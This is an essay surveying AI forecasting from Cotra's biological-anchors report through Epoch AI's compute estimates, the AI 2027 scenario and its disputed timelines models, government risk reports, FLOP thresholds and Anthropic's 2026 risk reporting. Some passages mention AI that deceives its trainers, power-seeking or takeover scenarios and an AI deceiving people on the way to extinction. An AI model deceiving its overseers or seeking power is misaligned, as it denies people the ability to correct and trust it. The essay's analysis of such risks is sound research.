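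Cotra influenced Kokotajlo without persuading him to accept her median date. He went through her spreadsheet, changed each input to the value he thought correct, and got a median of roughly 2030. When a critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition had come first, he replied that working with the model had changed his intuition, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. If he remembers this correctly, Cotra's report gave him the framework he used to disagree with her. This kind of influence is better than having him copy her median, but it doesn't extend to people who reject the framework.

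### Good predictions and good decisions

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, replied to Yudkowsky that poor predictions are not proof of poor decisions. A trader can decide well whether to buy a share and how to hedge against losses without working out the full range of its future prices. Karnofsky had often tried to put as little effort into a prediction as he could while still deciding well.

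His forecast had changed a lot since 2021, and he now gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by about 2031. But he had thought any probability between 10% and 50% by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action. He said he had spent a lot of time asking what his team should do if it had ten years, five or three. He also thought that following the people who forecast the earliest dates would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and more money spent.

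The distinction is sound, but it makes the reports look less useful. If any figure from 10% to 50% would have justified much the same action, an estimate of 18% could hardly have changed the grants, yet such investigations usually took more than a year. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a successful forecaster makes the related complaint that people ask how forecasting could improve decisions when they should start with a problem and see which tools solve it. Open Philanthropy did start with a problem, how much to bet on AI, but it placed the bet before it finished the reports. The reports may have been most useful for exposing the reasoning to people who could criticize it.

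### The two contests

The Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by FTX, also invited criticism of its views on AI. In September 2022 it launched a contest with prizes of up to $1.5 million for entries that moved its probabilities far enough in either direction. FTX collapsed that November, before the fund had judged the contest.

Ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement for the Future Fund's contest in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Work published since 23 September would be eligible, so people who had started writing for the Future Fund could still enter. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 across six prizes and received 135 submissions.

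| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its makers' control |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | AI that deceives its trainers about its goals is under 1% likely by default |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events can supply starting probabilities for an AI catastrophe |
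| Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| Bates | $25,000 | Forecasts of AI risk mislead when they ignore uncertainty about their inputs |

Yudkowsky claimed that all the prize money predictably went to arguments for later dates and lower risk. He was almost entirely right about the direction, since nobody won for arguing that AI would come sooner or was more dangerous. Halperin and his colleagues argued for later dates, and Pope, Wheaton, Cohen and Bates argued for lower risk. Freitas-Groff's approach is harder to classify, though it tends to produce low figures because nothing has yet wiped out humanity. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament whose superforecasters were much less worried than Open Philanthropy. He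 called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI.

Whether this shows bias depends on what the losing entries argued. If strong entries were evenly split between more and less alarm, the chance that all five winners would point towards less alarm is 1 in 32. If four fifths of strong entries pointed that way, the chance is about 1 in 3. The EA Forum's topic page for the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists unsuccessful posts on both sides, including "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" and "The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?", but it does not establish the proportions.

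There is also an innocent explanation, which is that Open Philanthropy wanted considerations that were new to it, and its staff had been reading arguments for high risk for years. Schukraft wrote that the judges had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have picked other winners. He did not report that any entry had changed the staff's probabilities. The contest shows that Open Philanthropy would pay for criticism from one side, but it gives little evidence about how the staff would have received a good argument from the other.

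Yudkowsky extended the charge to superforecasters, suggesting that they had guessed which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy secretly wanted. The details fit this explanation badly. Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament itself, which ran from June to October 2022, although it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research that December. Superforecasters in 2022 expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, when Cotra had already assumed $1 billion for 2025. One commenter pointed out that a cynic could just as easily predict that the funder would want outsiders to sound more extreme, so that its own views looked moderate. Because cynicism about the funder could explain either result, the forecasts give it little support. Yudkowsky conceded that he should give somewhat more weight to the possibility that the forecasts were honest and bad.

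### The survival of the essay

Open Philanthropy asked for essays that might change its own views in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). Essays also remained the usual way to argue about AI risk as a whole. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives his reasons for expecting catastrophe as a numbered list. Paul Christiano answered with a list of agreements and disagreements, and in 2025 the former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher still recommended it as the best account of why he and Yudkowsky differed. He did not recommend Carlsmith's report, which gave a probability for every step of its argument.

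Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) has features of both forms. Aschenbrenner, who had put the risk at 0.5% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote at report length and measured progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute, as Cotra and Davidson had. But he argued for a single scenario, in which AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, instead of weighting alternatives as the reports had. He also published no outside reviews with it.

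In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its conclusion as a certainty. A comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes the book and its publicity as unlike anything the institute had tried before. Yudkowsky suspected that effective altruists preferred to speak of a "worryingly high chance" of disaster largely because it was acceptable in polite company. Muehlhauser's reply shows that some people at Open Philanthropy were privately much more alarmed than that wording suggests. But cautious wording can also reflect real doubt, and a reader cannot tell from the tone whether it does.

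Amodei, once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, also made his case in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development and global cooperation. In it he committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's position explains much of that response, since an outsider making the same arguments could not have committed a company to them.

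## Epoch AI, from 2022

Cotra had to guess how fast algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, because few people had measured either. In April 2022 seven researchers founded Epoch AI to collect such data and use it to make forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, Jaime Sevilla, whose background was in mathematics and computer science, became director, and Tamay Besiroglu, who had led strategy at Metaculus, became associate director. The group worked closely with Open Philanthropy, and Davidson advised the group. Its first publications included visual guides to Davidson's report on priors and Cotra's report on biological anchors.

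A separate organisation, Epoch AI, was now measuring the inputs, but Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) also paid for most of its work. A first grant of $1.96 million in June 2022 supported 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists eight more grants, which bring the total to $47.8 million by October 2026, with nearly half of that given in the final month. Other donors include Jaan Tallinn, Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, but the listed gifts from all other donors total only about $2.2 million where amounts are stated. Open Philanthropy supplied about 96% of the donations whose size Epoch AI publishes. The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and payments from clients.

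### Training computation since 1952

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the founders' best-known early study, two months before the group launched. To measure how fast the computation used to train AI systems had grown, they estimated the training computation of 123 milestone systems and fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the estimates.

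| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 6 months | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 10 months | 2.3 times |

Amodei and Hernandez had earlier found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, using data from 15 systems, while another researcher had argued that growth stalled after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues thought both had fitted one line to two separate groups, ordinary systems and a few very expensive ones from large companies.

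The second group is the weak point. The researchers chose its members by intuition, then found a statistical rule to justify the choice. With only 16 systems, the doubling time could plausibly have been anything from 8 to 17 months. Over a decade, that means growth of about 50,000 times at the fast end and about 130 times at the slow end. The researchers warned that the apparently slow growth among the large systems might be noise. By 2025, Epoch AI put growth among the most compute-intensive models at five times a year.

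### Estimating a training run nobody has disclosed

Those trend lines depend on estimates for individual models, and many developers don't publish figures. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its staff estimate the missing figures.

They prefer to count operations. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of one), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so each parameter costs about six FLOP per token:

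training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's database.

OpenAI disclosed neither number for GPT-4, so Epoch AI worked from the hardware instead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and typically manage 30–50% of their peak. Taking 95 days and a third of the peak gives

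25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which matches the published estimate. At half the peak, the answer would be 3.2 × 10²⁵.

When even the hardware used to train a model is unknown, Epoch AI's staff estimate the training computation from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they use a curve relating score to computation, fitted to models whose computation they know. They estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. To test the method, they hid the known figures one at a time and tried to recover them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

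Each database entry has a grade indicating a 90% interval of within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. GPT-4 is one of Epoch AI's examples of the lowest grade. When growth is fivefold a year, a factor of 31 equals about two years of growth, and a factor of three equals about eight months. Even the lowest-graded entries are much more precise than Cotra's distribution for the computation needed, which covered more than twenty orders of magnitude.

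Deciding which computation to count is harder. Late in 2024, companies began training "reasoning" models, which get much of their skill from a further stage after the model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the savings with a model that costs $200 million for the first stage and $2 million for the second. With the new techniques, the same performance would cost $20 million for the first stage and $2 million for the second. The paper also raises the question of whether a small model's total should include the computation of a larger model that generated its training data. The benchmark method doesn't work for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they are allowed to run before answering.

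### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Epoch AI's Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to replace the biological anchors in Cotra's forecast. They objected that the forecast had too many free variables and did not cover milestones short of human-level AI, so nobody could test it early. They asked instead how much computation it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human's. They reasoned that a model that can write a whole scientific paper that passes for a scientist's must be about as competent as the scientist.

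They started from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments on language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The remainder, L − E, is the average evidence per token that a machine wrote the text.

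A perfect judge adds up this evidence. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If L − E is 0.02, reaching 2.2 takes about 110 tokens. People miss most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied this number by a "slowdown factor". A reader 50 times slower than the perfect judge would need about 5,500 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper.

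Under this law, with Epoch AI's central values for α and β, making the text pass for ten times as long takes about three million times the computation. This makes the forecast extremely sensitive to the slowdown factor, which came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Their middle 70% range was about 10 to 290, which alone changes the computation required by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The staff also had to guess the length of text that must pass. The scaling law came from experiments, but these two numbers are as much a matter of judgement as Cotra's weights.

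Unlike her weights, the slowdown could be measured. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for deciding quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. As of 2023, nobody had tested the method.

Nuño Sempere, the critic of worldview diversification, reviewed the paper, and Epoch AI published his review on its website. Sempere described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. It is conditional because it holds only if the scaling law does, and an upper bound because a model might transform the economy without writing like a person. In July 2023 Epoch AI's staff adjusted for this by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² became 10³⁰. The direction of the adjustment is sensible, but the fraction is another guess.

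Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimated a date by combining the requirement with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, as Cotra had done. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* then replaced some of these inputs with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

| Inputs | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's original defaults, 2023 | 2036 |
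| Tournament experts | 2052 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2065 |
| Epoch AI's defaults after its later revisions | 2029 |

Most of the gap between the tournament's dates and Epoch AI's original date came from two inputs, spending growth and, almost as important, the pace of algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected the cost of the largest training run to grow by 6–11% a year, whereas Epoch AI first assumed 34–91% and later 146–246%. The superforecasters also didn't believe the model itself. With their inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they said 3.75% when asked directly.

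The revised version gives 57% by 2030. Epoch AI warned that this only shows where current trends lead and isn't what its researchers believe all things considered. A reader who sees a median of 2029 on a chart may mistake it for the researchers' overall view.

### Limits to growth, and GATE

All of these forecasts assume that training runs can keep growing. In August 2024, Sevilla, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI asked whether runs could physically keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. They estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

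| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, central estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Supply of AI chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays as data moves between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

The tightest constraint limits the size of a training run, so Epoch AI's researchers concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. The weakness of this estimate is that feasible runs also need funding, and the researchers expected them to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers can also choose to use their chips for something else, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

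GATE, released in March 2025, is meant to explain the spending instead of extending a trend. It grew out of the debate on explosive growth reviewed in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). GATE simulates automation and growth as a loop in which investment buys chips and better algorithms, these automate a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, so it produces a set of scenarios more than a single forecast. The model needs a curve for how much computation it takes to automate a given share of tasks, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that investors plan ahead for the returns, which makes them spend early and heavily, although real investors are less sure what those returns will be.

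### Shorter papers and a public database

Barnett and Besiroglu's paper has 11 pages, including the references, while Cotra's draft had more than 200. Epoch AI now publishes much of its work as "data insights", each a chart with a short explanation. Anyone can download its database of over 3,700 models and reuse the data with credit. A reader who distrusts a trend can remove the doubtful models and refit the line, which is a better check than reading an author's statement of confidence.

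Epoch AI also records many of its corrections. The page for the Direct Approach model has nine dated notes from July 2023 to March 2024, covering bug fixes and changed inputs, but the technical appendix still gives the old rate of spending growth. According to the last note, Epoch AI has switched off the interactive controls because they no longer suited its new website. Ordinary readers can therefore no longer adjust the model, but its code is still available, so it has lasted better than The Uncertain Future's Java applet.

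### Clients and independence

Open Philanthropy's analysts wrote for their own employer, whereas Epoch AI also does paid work for outside clients. These have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office, the British government and investment firms such as Bridgewater. Epoch says it does not lobby or recommend policies, insists on editorial control over anything it publishes, and charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising clients. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but it gives the group a financial interest in the industry it measures.

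The sharpest dispute concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024 to test AI systems. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch AI revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, a critic on LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions.

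Besiroglu replied that Epoch AI had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set of problems to check OpenAI's results. Outsiders can take little assurance from a verbal promise, but they can take more from the separate set, because a model that had trained on the other problems should do noticeably worse on it.

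Epoch AI later published a result unfavorable to its client, OpenAI. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, although OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power. Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and access to data. OpenAI has remained a client, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data.

Critics raised a different worry the same month, when Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The three had written much of Epoch AI's research on automation, and some people who had supported that research as a public service felt they had helped train a competitor in the AI race. Epoch AI says that it is neutral on whether AI progress is good and that its staff disagree. It acknowledges on its funding page that many of its projects may help advance AI.

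### Findings to late 2026

Epoch AI increasingly measures what AI systems can do as well as what they cost. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Yet most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. Since progress sped up while training computation, which Cotra and the Direct Approach had tried to forecast, was growing slowly in leading models, the computation in a final training run has become a poorer guide to capability.

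AI companies' spending on computing has not slowed. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. It has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Another estimate that month put the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

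Epoch AI also tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees. One small research group's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but they test something closer to the automation modeled in GATE than a benchmark score does.

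## Scenarios, think-tank studies and government reports, 2023–2026

While Epoch AI measured the inputs that Cotra had guessed, other groups took up the forecasting. The best-known result is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over its programming, then its research, and become superintelligent within a year. Kokotajlo and his co-author Lifland had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and Alexander had reviewed Cotra's on his blog.

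Its authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The finished version has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. A story needs a date for each event, and in November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, still sees an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence won't arrive in 2027.

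Open Philanthropy's reports centre on their probabilities. *AI 2027* puts its probabilities, and code that readers can run, in supplements, so people who read only the story see one path that forks near the end.

### How the timelines model works

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

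One of their two methods extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with 50% success. Requiring 80% success makes the horizon about five times shorter. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on only a few models.

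AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* names Cotra's 2020 report as the earliest discussion of a horizon that its authors knew of. Cotra's horizon was an input to the cost of training, however, whereas METR's is a test result.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and assumed that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's was ten years, with a range up to 1,200 years. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take as long as the one before, 45% that each would take 10% less time, and 10% that doublings would slow down.

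The table applies the first two possibilities from March 2025. It leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research, as well as the model's smaller adjustments, such as the time needed to make the system cheap and fast.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date at a constant rate | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
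| 10 working years | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 working years | 23 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

In the last column, increasing the requirement 9,600-fold, from the first row to the last, delays the date by only a year. The shrinking intervals add up to a finite total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Anyone who accepts that curve must expect a superhuman coder by then, whatever horizon that requires.

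Lifland put more weight on the second method. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and extrapolates from past scores to estimate that AI systems will match the best humans on it in 2026. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between the test and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's medians for these gaps total about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and the medians from forecasters at the company FutureSearch total about 75. Most of these estimates are guesses. The model then shortens the total because AI should speed up the research.

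After considering factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median date of 2030 for a superhuman coder, Jurkovic gave 2028 and the FutureSearch forecasters gave 2033. All three dates are later than the one in the story.

### The dispute over the curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, criticised the models at length, and the accelerating curve was a main target. If the best model's horizon in March 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes, reaching Lifland's ten-year requirement would take ten extra doublings. At a constant rate, these would add almost four years, but on the accelerating curve they add only five months. The accelerating forecast therefore depends little on its starting measurement, since an error by a factor of 900 hardly changes it.

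Lifland answered that anyone who changes the starting point should adjust the other assumptions too. He thought acceleration was more likely at long horizons, because someone who can manage a one-month project needs little more skill to manage a two-month one. A model starting at one second should therefore get a lower chance of acceleration. In a May 2025 revision he had already made that chance rise with the horizon. His view is coherent, but it makes the early date depend on a theory about long tasks that no one could test with the data of 2025.

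AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits a few mistakes and rejects most of the criticisms. The team paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. Another defender argued that the curve-fitting had contributed little to the scenario and that critics should instead dispute the events in the story. If so, the models illustrate what the team already believed, and readers who trusted the story because of the models overestimated their role in it.

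The open code helped critics. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but still saw a use for imperfect models. Its author had earlier set the probability of acceleration to about zero in the simulation to see what happened. Lifland's May revision moved his median under the first method from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, using an assumption from Davidson's takeoff model. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a bug in the second method. In their example, AI should have sped up progress by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. Correcting this moved the median by about nine months.

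### Grading the story and revising the date

Because the story is specific, its authors could check it against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each measurable prediction into a pace, where 1 means events are moving as fast as predicted. Overall, events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

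The authors chose the measures and graded themselves, and the result depends on how the scores are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where events had mostly kept up. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and the 65% comes from averaging by category. METR's time horizons were either on schedule or a third behind, because an error in the graph published with the story made it differ from the model. In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast.

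Their forecasts changed more than the grades did. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would help along the way. The new milestone was an "automated coder", a system a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

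In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then gave medians of January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029 respectively. They also wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because people disagreed sharply about acceleration. They had mostly rejected similar criticisms a year earlier.

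They now preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2, expected an automated coder to require an uplift of 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The estimate of current uplift is the weak point, since a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2 and Anthropic's staff had reported about 4. The date moves to May 2029 if the starting uplift is 1.2 and to September 2027 if it is 4.

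A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave dates similar to those from the other two, and this agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledged in a footnote that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

### Think tanks and governments

Official bodies also wrote scenarios, but without dating individual events or giving odds. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), which has five scenarios for 2030. Its staff picked five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how countries cooperate, and combined different outcomes for each into consistent scenarios. In one, developers release powerful but unpredictable systems openly and accidents follow.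 In another, automation by a few large companies disrupts employment, and in a third AI disappoints. Officials were meant to test a policy against each scenario, so the scenarios had to be plausible and different more than officials had to know which was most likely.

RAND, an American research institute, has studied narrower questions. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Unlike any of Open Philanthropy's AI reports, the study was an experiment with a control group, but its result applies only to the models of 2023.

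In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, also at RAND, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They judged that nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone, but could not rule out extinction from the other two. An AI would also need to have extinction as a goal, control physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and keep running without them. These requirements resemble Carlsmith's premises without the probabilities. The report also sets a higher bar for catastrophe than Carlsmith, who included a permanent loss of human power even if people survived.

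The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 is the broadest of these documents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. In its scenarios to 2030, progress might slow or stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. Davidson modelled the last scenario and *AI 2027* dramatises it, but the international report does not weight any scenario over the others.

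These documents kept the long reports' outside review and attention to the quality of evidence but dropped the single probability of catastrophe, probably for several reasons. Such a large group would have trouble agreeing on one, as Carlsmith's reviewers did, with totals that differed by a factor of millions. A median would hide the group's disagreement, and newspapers would quote it as the official risk. A government that published a 5% chance of disaster would also have to explain why it allowed the work to continue.

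Lack of data is a weaker excuse, because governments estimate the odds of other rare disasters. The UK's *National Risk Register* (2023) puts the chance of a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%. Officials could publish a similar range for AI, or several experts' figures side by side. Leaving out the figures causes the same problem as in the early essays. The Government Office for Science's paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. Two ministers could agree with that finding while one puts the chance at 0.1% and the other at 30%.

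### Computing thresholds in law

Governments adopted one measure that forecasters use, the FLOP used in training. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer can contest the presumption, but must otherwise notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but a California law used the 10²⁶ figure again that September.

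The thresholds resemble entries in Cotra's table of anchors, but neither text refers to her report, and they serve a different purpose. Legislators wanted a threshold near the largest models of the day, above which a developer must answer questions. Even Cotra's lowest anchor had a median 100 times the American threshold.

A FLOP threshold is useful because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Outsiders find this harder to calculate. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, falls between the two thresholds, but its margin of error extends past both. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, after two years a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP can match one that would have needed nearly 10²⁶ at the start. The thresholds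 therefore work better for choosing which models to examine than for measuring danger.

### Anthropic's risk reports and the forecasts of November 2026

AI companies now write their own risk assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and committed to publishing Risk Reports. It must explain in them what its models can do, how they might cause serious harm, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. In some cases, outside reviewers must also examine the report with few or no redactions. Anthropic's staff can draw on evidence that Open Philanthropy's analysts never had, but they are judging products their employer wants to sell.

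*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses it when AI capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR, where Cotra now works, had spent months investigating the question with deep access to the company. Cotra had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted text, but she concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

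METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust the judgement of METR, which saw the data, on the most important parts. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's reviewers had no inside data but published their reasons.

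Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in their scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They all now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They could not yet explain why their model had been wrong, and warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made errors.

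Some readers thought they had moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Thezvi also thought people should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies first described their own progress.

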